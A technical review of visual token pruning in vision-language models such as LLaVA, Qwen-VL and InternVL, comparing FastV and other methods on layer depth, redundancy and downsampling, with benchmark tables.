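FastV leads in four of the five columns, but only by up to 2.8 points, and each score has a margin of error of 1.3 to 1.8 points, so this is weak support for text guidance. SparseVLM, which scores tokens using selected words in the question, does better with one image, at 81.3. But it had the worst result on RefCOCO, an average accuracy of 4.8%, even though those questions also name the object to find.

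Endo and colleagues' results support text guidance more strongly, provided that the score leaves out RoPE and pruning happens later. At layer 8, choosing tokens by that score outperforms choosing evenly spaced tokens, with 49.0 against 42.2 on TextVQA and 27.1 against 24.6 on OCID-Ref. Evenly spaced tokens still do better on RefCOCO, with 34.8 against 29.2, perhaps because drawing a box requires the model to locate the object's edges as well as identify it.

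## How deep in the language model image tokens are still needed

Endo and colleagues got better scores by pruning at layer 8 instead of layer 3, which suggests that the model still needs some visual tokens after layer 2. FastV's explanation is that the first two layers collect the image's content in a few text tokens, and later layers read it from there. If so, a model should be able to lose all its visual tokens after layer 2, but FastV's results only show that it can lose half.

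### Removing every visual token

Visual token withdrawal (VTW) allows a direct test of how deep visual tokens are needed, because it keeps all of them up to a chosen layer and then deletes them all. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for VTW on LLaVA-1.5-7B at two settings, averaging 192 and 64 visual tokens per layer. Over 32 layers, the first setting keeps all 576 tokens for the first ten or eleven layers, and the second keeps them for the first three or four.

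| Benchmark | Tokens in all layers | Tokens in the first 10–11 layers | Tokens in the first 3–4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 1,862 | 1,533 | 953 |
| MMBench | 64.6 | 61.2 | 22.0 |
| POPE | 85.9 | 51.3 | 25.2 |
| GQA | 62.0 | 46.3 | 38.9 |
| TextVQA | 58.3 | 48.1 | 43.0 |
| ScienceQA | 69.5 | 67.6 | 65.2 |

Most of the image's content clearly hasn't reached the text tokens by layer 4. The small loss on ScienceQA is weak evidence against this, since the model can apparently answer many of those questions without the picture. The OCR text that many evaluations include in the prompt probably limits the loss on TextVQA.

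Removing all visual tokens does work in deep layers. *HiDrop* (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B failed badly when it lost them in the shallow or middle layers, but not in the deep ones. In *VisiPruner* (2025), discarding them from layer 26 changed the GQA score only from 61.95 to 61.91. FastV's explanation that image information moves into other tokens therefore seems right, but the move seems to happen later than FastV proposed.

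### The information horizon

Wu and colleagues measure how much each visual token still has to offer after a given layer. The whole input first passes through layers 1 to i as usual. They then delete every visual token except token k, run the remaining layers and record the probability of the correct answer. Finally, they delete token k as well and repeat the run. The token's information is the difference:

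Iᵢ(k) = p(y | text and token k) − p(y | text only)

where y is the first token of the correct answer. The text tokens have already absorbed whatever they took from the image in the first i layers, so the measure captures only what they have not yet absorbed.

In the first seven layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, these values differ widely between tokens. In a baseball photograph, for example, tokens covering the player have high values and tokens covering the grass have low ones. The differences shrink from about layer 9, and by layer 16 all values are close to zero. Wu and colleagues use the term "information horizon" for the layer from which all visual tokens can be removed without loss.

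| Model | Layers | Horizon on general questions | Horizon on reading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | about 16 (50% of depth) | about 24 (75%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | about 20 (71%) | about 27 (96%) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | about 20 (56%) | about 34 (94%) |

In the two newer models, text reading depends on visual tokens almost to the last layer. Wu and colleagues think models with better vision use visual tokens in deeper layers. This is plausible, but a weak model also has less accuracy to lose when the tokens are removed. On the text-reading tests in this experiment, LLaVA-1.5 stays below 40%, while Qwen2.5-VL reaches about 80%.

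The type of question seems to matter in every model, though the studies disagree on some benchmarks. In *TOP-RL* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Xie and colleagues also deleted all visual tokens at one layer after another. Like Wu and colleagues, they found an early cut-off for ScienceQA and a late one for TextVQA. However, they found a late cut-off for POPE, where Wu and colleagues found an early one.

### What the measure misses

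Testing tokens one at a time misses information that exists only in combinations of tokens. If the question is whether two cars have the same colour, and each car fits in one token, the model can only guess from either token alone. Both tokens could therefore get a value near zero, even though together they determine the answer. The same can happen when a word is split between two tokens. The average can also be near zero because some tokens raise the probability of the right answer and others lower it.

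The alternative is to remove one token from the full set and measure how much the probability drops. This measure has the opposite weakness: if two tokens show the same thing, removing either one changes nothing. Wu and colleagues compared the two measures at layer 3 of LLaVA-1.5 and found that testing each token alone gave equal or better pruning results, especially when few tokens remained.

Wu and colleagues also located the horizon by deleting all visual tokens together and checking the benchmark score, a test that would reveal a loss of combined information. The horizon therefore does not depend on measuring tokens one at a time, but the maps of individual tokens are less certain.

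They also found that removing the 75% of tokens with the lowest values at layer 10 raised LLaVA-1.5's MME score by 27.8% and its TextVQA score by 6.1%. They conclude that uninformative tokens distract the model. But calculating the values requires the correct answer, which no practical pruning method has, so this selection favours tokens that push the model towards that answer.

### The last layers of newer models

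Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses its last few layers to read text. Wu and colleagues combined DivPrune with a second pruning step near the end of the language model. All three versions in the table keep an average of 50% of the visual tokens per layer.

| Benchmark | DivPrune only | DivPrune, then no visual tokens from layer 26 | DivPrune, then a random quarter from layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 2,291 | 2,308 | 2,302 |
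| TextVQA | 83.1 | 75.8 | 82.8 |
| DocVQA | 92.7 | 89.8 | 92.9 |
| OCRBench | 84.1 | 79.9 | 83.3 |

Deleting all visual tokens for the last two or three layers lowers the TextVQA score by 7.3 points but does not lower the MME score. Keeping a random quarter of the original tokens avoids nearly all of the loss, so these layers need some visual tokens but not particular ones. This fits the same study's finding that no pruning method beat random selection in Qwen2.5-VL from layer 21 onward on MME or from layer 24 onward on TextVQA.

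Longer reasoning also needs visual tokens in the model's later layers. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, removed all visual tokens from the last 5, 10 or 15 layers of several recent models. WeMath contains mathematics problems with pictures, LogicVista tests logical reasoning about images, and HallusionBench tests whether illusions or prior expectations mislead the model.

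| Model and benchmark | No removal | Last 5 layers | Last 10 | Last 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, WeMath | 72.3 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, LogicVista | 50.9 | 47.5 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, HallusionBench | 73.8 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 68.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, WeMath | 72.0 | 71.4 | 69.8 | 59.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, LogicVista | 46.2 | 46.4 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, HallusionBench | 70.6 | 69.4 | 68.7 | 67.1 |

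Both models have 36 layers, so the last column shows removal after layer 21, just past the horizon of layer 20 that Wu and colleagues found for InternVL3.5-8B on general questions. With removal at that depth, InternVL3.5-8B keeps 95% of its HallusionBench score, but only 83% of its WeMath score and 72% of its LogicVista score. A horizon measured on short general questions is therefore unreliable for reasoning tasks.

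Relative depth isn't a reliable guide to when visual tokens can be removed either. Removing them for the last 15 of Qwen3-VL-32B's 64 layers lowers its WeMath score from 74.3 to 53.9. The loss is almost the same in the 8B model, where the removal starts 58% of the way through the network, compared with 77% in the 32B model.

### All of them late, or half of them early

Even if a model can drop all visual tokens after layer 20, it may not be able to drop half of them after layer 2, because layers 3 to 20 may still use details from tokens that FastV would have deleted. Conversely, being able to drop half of the tokens early doesn't mean the model can drop the rest by layer 20. If several similar tokens cover every object, half of them may be unnecessary from the start while the model needs the other half until layer 24.

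In a 28-layer model, removing all visual tokens after layer 20 saves at most 29% of the computation on them, while removing half after layer 2 saves about 46%. If the model has to read text in the image and the horizon is at layer 27, removing all of them there saves less than 4%.

Information moving to text tokens by layer 2 therefore doesn't explain FastV's success on LLaVA-1.5. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*. They found that about 30% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens are nearly identical to one another and across images. Deleting these "dead" tokens before the first layer raised the average score on 12 tests from 52.7 to 53.7, while deleting the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1.

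Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL do not have these repetitive groups of tokens, so some of the redundancy that made FastV look safe may be specific to LLaVA-1.5's encoder.

### Pruning later

Pruning visual tokens at a middle layer instead of an early one lets the model extract more information from the image first, but it takes more computation. *STAR* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that pruning in the middle layers of the language model worked better than pruning in the first few. Its method removes 10% of the visual tokens before the language model and most of the rest after layer 14. The table shows results on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its second column estimates computation from the number of visual tokens that pass through each layer.

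| Method | Computation on visual tokens | GQA | TextVQA | MME | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 100% | 61.9 | 58.3 | 1,492 | 79.8 |
| FastV, 288 tokens left | 53% | 60.1 | 58.3 | 1,485 | 80.7 |
| FastV, 58 tokens left | 16% | 51.1 | 54.6 | 1,176 | 69.3 |
| STAR, 58 tokens left | 45% | 61.0 | 57.8 | 1,505 | 79.5 |

With 58 tokens left, STAR beats FastV easily, but it does almost three times as much computation. FastV at 288 tokens is a fairer comparison, and its scores are close to STAR's. On this model, pruning heavily after layer 14 works about as well as halving the tokens after layer 2, with slightly less computation.

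The LLaVA-NeXT results in the same paper are hard to trust. FastV's TextVQA and POPE scores with 29 tokens left are identical to the unpruned model's, which suggests a copying error. On LLaVA-1.5, the paper also lists the same computation for FastV whether it keeps 288, 58 or 29 tokens.

Pruning image tokens at a later layer may matter more for charts. *Efficient Token Pruning for LLaDA-V* (2026) reports a ChartQA score of 35.3 when pruning by attention at layer 3, compared with 77.0 at layer 15. LLaDA-V generates text by diffusion instead of word by word, so it is unclear how far this result applies to ordinary models.

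### Pruning in steps

Progressive pruning is a compromise that removes some tokens early and more at later layers. The TOP-RL paper compares it with one-step FastV on LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, using TextVQA and ScienceQA. One-step FastV removes 50% or 80% of the tokens at layer 8. The progressive version removes 50% at layer 8, then raises the total removed to 75% at layer 16 and 87.5% at layer 24.

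Wang and colleagues report that the progressive version loses little accuracy compared with removing 50% at once, although it computes less. They also report a clear advantage over removing 80% at once for a similar amount of computation. If the shares refer to the original number of tokens, however, the progressive version does about a fifth more computation on visual tokens in a 28-layer model (52% of the full amount, against 43% for the one-step version). The experiment also starts at layer 8, so it doesn't show whether progressive pruning would prevent the accuracy loss from FastV's usual cut after layer 2.

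Comparisons at an equal average number of tokens per layer can also mislead, because a method that makes its first cut later must keep fewer tokens afterwards. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Wu and colleagues raised FastV's relative score from 60.9% to 77.8% at an average of 64 tokens by also pruning tokens at random at layer 20. But plain FastV kept all 576 tokens for three layers, which used most of the budget and left only 2% of the tokens for the remaining layers. The combined version made its first cut one layer earlier and could keep 6% until layer 20, which probably accounts for much of the gain.

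Choosing better tokens seems to help more than spreading the cuts over several layers. In the TOP-RL tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with an average of 64 tokens, one-step FastV kept 66.5% of the model's performance, and the progressive methods PyramidDrop and SparseVLM kept 76.0% and 78.0%. DivPrune and VisionZip, which select tokens once, before the language model starts, kept 87.1% and 87.9%. TOP-RL, which trains a small network to prune in stages, kept 91.0%, so progressive pruning can do well if the selection is good.

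### Skipping the first layers

Fan and colleagues argue that the first layers of the language model often do nothing useful for visual tokens and sometimes do harm. They retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B so that the visual tokens skipped the early layers. When the tokens entered at layer 5, the average score rose from 52.7 to 53.3, mostly because accuracy at locating objects rose from 54.0 to 56.8. Scores on reading text barely changed. When the tokens entered at layer 10, the average fell to 51.3.

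This finding is compatible with the advice to prune later. A model whose visual tokens enter at layer 5 still has all of them in the middle layers, whereas FastV deletes many of them before those layers begin. Both results suggest that LLaVA-1.5 extracts most of the information it uses from image tokens in the middle layers.

The finding conflicts with FastV's explanation, because skipping the first two layers should have done serious damage if they had to collect the image's content. However, retraining may have let the model move that work to later layers. The experiment therefore shows that early processing is unnecessary, but the original model may still use it. The study did not include a newer model retrained in this way.

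Visual tokens need some processing inside the language model. In another retrained version, Fan and colleagues switched off one of the two steps that update visual tokens, and accuracy at locating objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2. The paper's main and detailed results are inconsistent about whether this step was attention between visual tokens or the feed-forward network.

### Early removal in Qwen3-VL

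In Qwen3-VL, FastV prunes image tokens after layer 2, before DeepStack adds the last of its three sets of image features. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian et al., 2026) measured how much these added features matter by replacing different inputs with zeros. The table gives accuracy on GQA questions about attributes such as colour.

| Image features the model receives | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
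|---|---|---|
| All | 72.5 | 72.8 |
| Only those at the input | 72.2 | 71.9 |
| Only those added in the first three layers | 54.5 | 67.6 |
| None | 31.6 | 43.2 |

Removing all three added sets lowers the score by less than one point, so ranking tokens without the third set should do little harm on questions like these. The same seems to hold for documents. When Du and colleagues shrank DocVQA pages until the 8B model lost about half of its score, restoring only the added features to their sharp version recovered almost none of the loss. These experiments remove or blur features but keep every token, so they are only indirect evidence about pruning.

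When Jiang and colleagues prune Qwen3-VL-8B, they also delete the features added to each removed token, as the design requires. None of these studies compares pruning after layer 2 with pruning after layer 3, which would isolate the effect of the missing set of features.

Which layers attend to the image may matter more than the missing features. Sammani and Deligiannis found that generated words attend to the image most strongly in Qwen3-VL's middle layers and much less in the early ones. FastV therefore ranks tokens before the layers where attention to the image is strongest.

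FastV's measured accuracy losses on Qwen3-VL range from mild to severe. *How Many Visual Tokens Do Multimodal Language Models Need?* (2026) reports that the 32B version retained 96.5% of its average accuracy on mostly general tests with 60% of the visual tokens kept. *Why and When Visual Token Pruning Fails?* (2026) reports that the 4B version retained only 55.7% on visual reasoning tests with a third kept.

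FastV's early ranking can't be the main reason for the loss on reasoning, because DivPrune, which ignores attention, did just as badly at 55.2%. The paper attributes the loss to the model needing different parts of the image at different steps of reasoning. Its remedy, which restores deleted tokens when the relevant part of the image changes, raised FastV to 82.9% and DivPrune to 83.8%.

Sammani and Deligiannis similarly found that the effect of removing visual tokens depends on when they are removed. Removing all of them from every layer after Qwen3-VL-8B had generated 50 tokens of its answer lowered its WeMath score from 72.3 to 64.6. Removing them after 200 tokens lowered it only to 71.7, although many answers had probably ended by then.

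## Whether redundancy grows with the number of tokens

*ERASE* (Lee, Min and Kim, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B produces about 3,000 visual tokens for a 2K image and about 16,000 for a 4K image. Whether the additional tokens are redundant depends on the definition, since researchers use the word for patches with identical pixels, tokens with similar vectors, and tokens that the question doesn't need. A long sequence can be highly redundant in one of these senses and hardly at all in another.

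### Identical pixels, similar vectors, unneeded tokens

Two patches of blank margin can be identical pixel for pixel. A program can find such duplicates without running any model, and deleting one loses no visual content because the other contains the same pixels.

Two patches of grass have different pixels, but the encoder may give them similar vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.38 between visual tokens, compared with 0.04 between word tokens, and interprets the difference as a sign of redundancy. This is weak evidence because 0.38 is far from duplication, and a component shared by all visual vectors would raise the average without making any two tokens interchangeable.

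The last sense of redundancy depends on the question. A model asked for the title of a slide doesn't need the tokens for the footnote, even if the footnote appears nowhere else. Lee and colleagues build their pruning method on this distinction. It first drops patches that have no edges and little variation in brightness, whatever the question is. Inside the language model, it then drops tokens that receive little attention from the question, once at layer 2 and again about two thirds of the way through.

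Their tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B also show that tokens with similar vectors can hold different information. DART removes tokens whose vectors resemble those of other tokens. When it kept an average of 45% of the tokens per layer, it lowered the DocVQA score from 94.8 to 85.4 and the InfoVQA score from 82.3 to 60.6. FastV lowered them only to 93.2 and 74.9. On MMBench, the two methods scored less than a point apart. The encoder probably produces similar vectors for tokens of small print even when they show different words.

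*Text or Pixels?* (Li, Lan and Zhou, 2025) separates the senses even more clearly with an experiment on printed text. Li, Lan and Zhou hid one number in each of several long passages, turned the passages into images and asked the model to find the number. They measured how much text an image could hold before accuracy fell more than three points below the same model's accuracy on ordinary text. Qwen2.5-VL-72B could handle about 1,290 text tokens in an image of 635 visual tokens, 1,770 in one of 782, and 2,369 in one of 998. GPT-4.1-mini showed the same pattern.

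The amount of readable text grew at least as fast as the number of visual tokens, so the extra tokens did not duplicate each other. Almost all of them were still unnecessary for the question, because the answer was a single number. The image alone does not show which tokens are unnecessary.

### Duplicate patches by benchmark

Identical pixels are the easiest kind of redundancy to count. *PixelPrune* (Wang et al.) divided benchmark images into 32×32-pixel blocks, each the area of one Qwen3-VL token, and counted the blocks that have an exact copy elsewhere in the same image. The table lists ten of its sixteen benchmarks, ordered from smallest to largest images. In the ScreenSpot tests, a model must locate a button or other element in a screenshot.

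| Benchmark | Content | Mean size in pixels | Duplicate blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | School diagrams | 609×486 | 37.7% |
| ChartQA | Charts | 768×584 | 40.8% |
| ScreenSpot V2, desktop | Screenshots | 1369×907 | 42.3% |
| MMLongBench-Doc | Long documents | 1284×1405 | 52.4% |
| ScreenSpot V2, web | Screenshots | 2397×1348 | 63.6% |
| InfoVQA | Infographics | 1141×2929 | 28.6% |
| DocVQA | Document pages | 1775×2082 | 33.4% |
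| ScreenSpot Pro, CAD | Screenshots | 3448×1190 | 40.3% |
| ScreenSpot Pro, scientific | Screenshots | 2716×1616 | 77.6% |
| ScreenSpot Pro, operating systems | Screenshots | 3926×2118 | 41.7% |

The share of duplicates averages 51.4% across the nine sets of screenshots and 39.7% across the seven sets of documents. It does not rise steadily with resolution, and its rank correlation with image size across all sixteen sets is only about 0.2. Among the documents, the two sets with the largest images, DocVQA and InfoVQA, have the fewest duplicates. The share depends more on how densely the page or screen is filled than on its pixel count.

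The share of duplicates doesn't grow across benchmarks because the images differ, and larger ones usually show more content. For a given page, though, the share should grow with resolution. Doubling the width and height at which a clean page is rendered turns every blank block into four blank blocks, and some partly blank blocks produce new blank ones.

Exact matching also misses near-duplicates, such as blocks of white paper that differ only by slight scanner noise. Wang and colleagues tested this with a pruning method that predicts each image block from its neighbours above and to the left, and drops the block if the prediction matches. With exact matching, the method kept 70.1% of the DocVQA tokens, and Qwen3-VL-2B scored 92.0, compared with 92.7 for the full image. When they allowed each pixel to differ by up to a tenth of the brightness range, the method kept only 45.1% of the tokens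 and the model still scored 91.7.

Exact matching removed very few tokens from photographs, dropping 0.3% on V\*, a test about small objects in large photographs, 2.3% on RealWorldQA and 5.3% on MMBench. In most studies photographs tolerate pruning best, yet they contain hardly any identical patches, while documents usually tolerate it worst and contain many. Duplicate pixels therefore can't be why FastV does well on general questions.

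On documents, the score depends heavily on which tokens are removed. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 95.7 on DocVQA with the full image. With 70.1% of the tokens kept, the model scored 95.5 when the method removed duplicates and 72.8 when it removed random patches. Random removal here is harsher than random pruning after layer 2 because it deletes patches before they reach the encoder.

Even exact duplicates can be useful to a model. On ScreenSpot V2, removing them lowered the 2B model's accuracy from 90.6 to 81.4, although a program could reconstruct the full screenshot from what was left. Extra training on pruned screenshots restored it to 90.6. On the harder ScreenSpot Pro, accuracy fell from 50.2 to 36.5 and recovered to 47.6. Before the extra training, the model may have used the blank areas to judge positions. A drop in accuracy after pruning therefore doesn't prove that the deleted tokens held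 unique information.

### Equal fractions and equal counts

Comparing LLaVA-1.5 with LLaVA-NeXT is a more direct test, because several studies ran the same pruning methods on both. The comparison can hold constant either the fraction of tokens kept (11.1% is 64 tokens for LLaVA-1.5 but 320 for LLaVA-NeXT) or the number kept.

Two methods from 2026 give the best scores. One is FSR, from *Focus-Scan-Refine* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which works in three steps before the language model starts. It keeps tokens that are important according to both the encoder's attention and their relevance to the question, adds tokens that differ as much as possible from those, and merges some of the discarded tokens into the added ones. The 320 tokens it keeps therefore also hold some information from discarded tokens.

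Wang, Yang and Shen (2026), in *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy*, present EADP. It compares every word of the question with every visual token and ignores words such as "is", whose matches spread evenly over the image. It then chooses the set of kept tokens Y that maximizes

Σⱼ sⱼ · max over i in Y of Sim(vᵢ, vⱼ)

where sⱼ is the relevance of token j to the question and Sim is the cosine similarity between two tokens. Every original token should have a similar token among the survivors, and this matters more for tokens that are relevant to the question. The formula thus combines vector similarity with the needs of the question.

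The table gives relative scores on nine tests, mostly general ones. The FastV, DivPrune, CDPruner and FSR rows come from Tong and colleagues, and the EADP scores are ratios of the averages reported in the EADP paper. CDPruner resembles DivPrune but also uses the question.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, 128 tokens (22.2%) | LLaVA-NeXT, 640 tokens (22.2%) | LLaVA-1.5, 64 tokens (11.1%) | LLaVA-NeXT, 320 tokens (11.1%) |
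|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 89.6 | 94.4 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| DivPrune | 96.2 | 97.7 | 93.3 | 95.2 |
| CDPruner | 97.6 | 99.3 | 95.7 | 97.3 |
| FSR | 98.3 | 99.9 | 96.1 | 97.6 |
| EADP | 97.8 | 100.0 | 95.8 | 98.3 |

When the same fraction of tokens is pruned, the longer sequence keeps more of its score under every method. The advantage is small, between 1.5 and 2.5 points for the four newer methods.

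FastV's row is less reliable. Its LLaVA-NeXT scores at 320 tokens include the same 49.5 on POPE and 20.0 on MM-Vet that Takezoe and colleagues list, so this is not an independent replication. On LLaVA-1.5, the same study lists lower FastV scores on GQA and TextVQA with 192 tokens than with 128, so these figures probably come from different runs.

The advantage nearly disappears on TextVQA, the only one of the nine tests that is mainly about reading. When EADP keeps 11.1% of the tokens, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT both retain 94.5% of their TextVQA score. At 5.6% of the tokens, LLaVA-1.5 retains 90.5% and LLaVA-NeXT 89.9%.

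Tong and colleagues also report that LLaVA-NeXT-13B scored 101.7% of its original average after FSR removed 77.8% of its tokens, and suggest that the redundant tokens had been a distraction. Most of the gain comes from MM-Vet, where the score rose from 36.6 to 44.1. Even FastV scores 43.8 there, so the unpruned score is probably too low. Without MM-Vet, the relative score is 100.5%.

At equal counts, the picture changes. The next table sorts EADP's results by the number of tokens that reach the language model.

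| Visual tokens | Model | Average of nine tests | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | LLaVA-1.5 | 62.2 | 55.0 |
| 128 | LLaVA-1.5 | 63.5 | 56.5 |
| 160 | LLaVA-NeXT | 63.4 | 54.2 |
| 320 | LLaVA-NeXT | 65.2 | 57.0 |
| 576 (all) | LLaVA-1.5 | 64.9 | 58.2 |
| 640 | LLaVA-NeXT | 66.3 | 59.2 |
| 2,880 (all) | LLaVA-NeXT | 66.3 | 60.3 |

At similar token counts, LLaVA-NeXT loses more of its unpruned score than LLaVA-1.5, which starts with a shorter sequence. LLaVA-NeXT keeps 95.6% with 160 tokens, while LLaVA-1.5 keeps 97.8% with 128. LLaVA-NeXT's average is then 63.4, about the same as LLaVA-1.5's, and it does worse on TextVQA. With 640 tokens, LLaVA-NeXT matches its unpruned average of 66.3, although it loses 1.1 points on TextVQA. FSR gives a similar result, with LLaVA-1.5 keeping 99.1% at 192 tokens and LLaVA-NeXT keeping 97.6% at 320.

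These results are consistent if the number of tokens a model needs grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. In EADP, LLaVA-1.5 keeps 97.8% of its performance with 128 tokens and 95.8% with 64. By interpolation between EADP's scores, LLaVA-NeXT needs about 280 and 170 tokens to keep the same percentages. Its sequence is five times as long, but it needs only 2.2 to 2.6 times as many tokens.

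A fit on a single model points the same way. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glance, then Select*, measured how far pruning shifts the word predictions of Qwen3.5-4B, and derived a budget for each image of

K ∝ N^0.45

where N is the number of tokens before pruning and K the number to keep. Five times as many tokens would then call for about 2.1 times the budget.

This agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the formula could describe the best way to divide tokens among images rather than how many each image needs. Suppose the loss depends only on the kept fraction, as (K/N)^−a. Every image then needs the same fraction to reach the same loss, so longer sequences are no more redundant. But dividing a fixed number of tokens among images to minimize the total loss gives K ∝ N^(a/(a+1)), which still keeps a smaller fraction of the tokens in larger images. An exponent of 0.45 corresponds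 to an a of about 0.8.

### Small photographs on a large canvas

A more serious problem with the comparison between the two LLaVA models is that both studies fixed LLaVA-NeXT's input at 672 by 672 pixels, so every image produced 2,880 tokens. This enlarges small photographs and makes pruning look easier, as the fixed inputs for Qwen2.5-VL do.

The effect can be large on MMBench. Qwen2-VL uses an average of 251 input tokens per question, which corresponds to an image of fewer than 197,000 pixels, or about 444 by 444. A 672 by 672 canvas has more than twice as many pixels, so over half of its pixels come from interpolation, and the thumbnail repeats the picture. Pruning to 320 tokens still leaves more than Qwen2-VL would use for the whole image.

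The problem is less severe for the photographs in POPE, which come from COCO and usually measure 640 pixels on the longer side. LLaVA-1.5 has to shrink them to 336 pixels, so the larger canvas restores real detail. But the advantage in the table is only about two points. Enlarged images could account for much of it, and differences in the two models' training data could account for some.

Qwen's models don't fit a simple relation between sequence length and redundancy. The EADP study also fixed their inputs, at 1,296 tokens for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1,024 for Qwen3-VL-8B. It reported their relative scores with roughly a tenth of the tokens kept.

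| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5, 64 of 576 | LLaVA-NeXT, 320 of 2,880 | Qwen2.5-VL, 128 of 1,296 | Qwen3-VL, 128 of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, English | 95.7 | 98.2 | 93.4 | 92.6 |
| MMBench, Chinese | 91.4 | 97.6 | 92.3 | 92.7 |
| MME | 92.7 | 98.7 | 92.8 | 90.2 |
| TextVQA | 94.5 | 94.5 | 77.9 | 78.9 |

The Qwen models start with about twice as many tokens as LLaVA-1.5 and keep twice as many after pruning. Even so, they retain about the same share of their scores on the general tests and a much smaller share on TextVQA. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-VL's reasoning depends more closely on its visual tokens. Each Qwen2.5-VL token also merges four patches, so 1,296 tokens represent 5,184 patches, more than LLaVA-NeXT encodes.

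Qwen2.5-VL's TextVQA score also has more room to drop, since it is 84.5 without pruning, and OCR text in the prompt may inflate the LLaVA scores.

FSR shows a similar gap. It keeps 84.0% of the average score on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 10% of the tokens, compared with 97.6% on LLaVA-NeXT with 11.1%. On Qwen2.5-VL, FSR had to run without its measure of relevance to the question, because that measure needs a CLIP text encoder, which the model lacks.

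### Images at their own size

A better test would compare small and large images within one model, each at its natural size. The results for Qwen3.5-4B in *Glance, then Select* come close to this test. The model's token count follows the image size, and Wang and colleagues used DivPrune to keep exactly 5% of each image's visual tokens on fourteen benchmarks. The table shows relative scores.

| Type of benchmark | Relative scores | Average |
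|---|---|---|
| General | GQA 76, MMMU 90, MMBench 80, MME 76, POPE 86 | 82 |
| High-resolution scenes | V\* 87, HR-Bench 4K 94, HR-Bench 8K 97, MME-RealWorld 78, HRScene 79 | 87 |
| Text and documents | TextVQA 61, OCRBench 31, DocVQA 34, InfoVQA 27 | 38 |

Large scenes tolerate pruning slightly better than the smaller images in the general tests. On HR-Bench, which uses 4K and 8K images, the model keeps 94% and 97% of its scores. A 4K image has about 50,000 patches, or 12,500 tokens after merging, so keeping 5% leaves about 625 tokens, while an MMBench image would be left with about a dozen. The five-point advantage is modest given how many more tokens the large scenes keep.

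Documents are an exception to this pattern. A DocVQA page takes far more tokens than an MMBench picture, yet Qwen3.5-4B keeps only a third of its DocVQA score after pruning. If length alone determined redundancy, the model would keep more of its score on DocVQA than on MMBench. Part of the difference arises because guessing earns a respectable score on multiple-choice tests such as HR-Bench and none on DocVQA, but guessing can't explain the whole 46-point gap between MMBench and DocVQA.

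These scores also underestimate how many tokens are dispensable, because the model had not been trained on pruned images. With DivPrune and no training, the model kept 71.3% of its performance across all fourteen tests. Training it to reproduce its own answers to the full images raised this to 85.6% with the same selector. The full method, which also trains a small network to predict where the answer is and encodes only the relevant regions at full resolution, reached 91.6%. All three used the same number of tokens in the language model. For most of these questions, at least 95% of the tokens are unnecessary if the right ones remain and the model has been trained to use them.

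### Shrinking the image instead

None of these comparisons shows whether the questions needed the extra detail. Downsampling can help check this because it reduces the number of tokens by discarding fine detail across the whole image. If a model scores as well with downsampled images as with pruned tokens, the benchmark result is not evidence that pruning preserved more than a coarse view.

The most thorough test of this kind is VTC-Bench (a different project from VTCBench), which Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*. They used Qwen2-VL-7B because it accepts images of almost any size, whereas LLaVA-1.5 would enlarge a shrunken image again and produce the same 576 tokens. They allowed images of up to 2.4 million pixels, about 3,072 tokens, so that only a few very large ones had to be shrunk before the experiment.

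To match a method that prunes a share C of the tokens, they divided the width and height of the image by D, where

1/D² = 1 − C

Halving an image's height and width reduces the token count as much as 75% pruning, and cutting them to a third reduces it as much as 88.9% pruning. The table compares this downsampling with FastV. The bottom row averages the relative scores over eight tests, including the Chinese version of MMBench.

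| Benchmark | All tokens | Downsampling, 75% fewer | FastV, 75% fewer | Downsampling, 88.9% fewer | FastV, 88.9% fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 62.3 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 55.5 | 52.3 |
| MMBench | 78.9 | 75.0 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 65.0 |
| MME | 2,306 | 2,259 | 2,083 | 2,127 | 1,854 |
| POPE | 88.4 | 86.2 | 84.5 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| MMStar | 57.1 | 50.1 | 44.6 | 44.0 | 40.3 |
| OCRBench | 80.7 | 64.9 | 42.0 | 48.8 | 25.9 |
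| ChartQA | 81.6 | 65.0 | 58.1 | 24.8 | 32.9 |
| Average relative score | 100 | 91.0 | 83.2 | 77.6 | 70.2 |

Downsampling beats FastV on every test when both remove 75% of the tokens. It also makes the encoder faster, which FastV cannot do. Downsampling could remove 93.75% of the tokens while staying above 70% of the original performance, but the pruning methods could remove only 88.9%.

The comparison is probably a little unfair to FastV. Liao and colleagues ran it with the *EffiVLM-Bench* software, which averages the fraction of tokens kept over all layers. Because FastV keeps every token in the first two layers, it may have been left with about 19% of them after layer 2 instead of 25%, and 4% instead of 11.1%. But VisionZip, which selects its tokens before the language model and so isn't affected, also scores below downsampling, with averages of 84.9 and 72.5.

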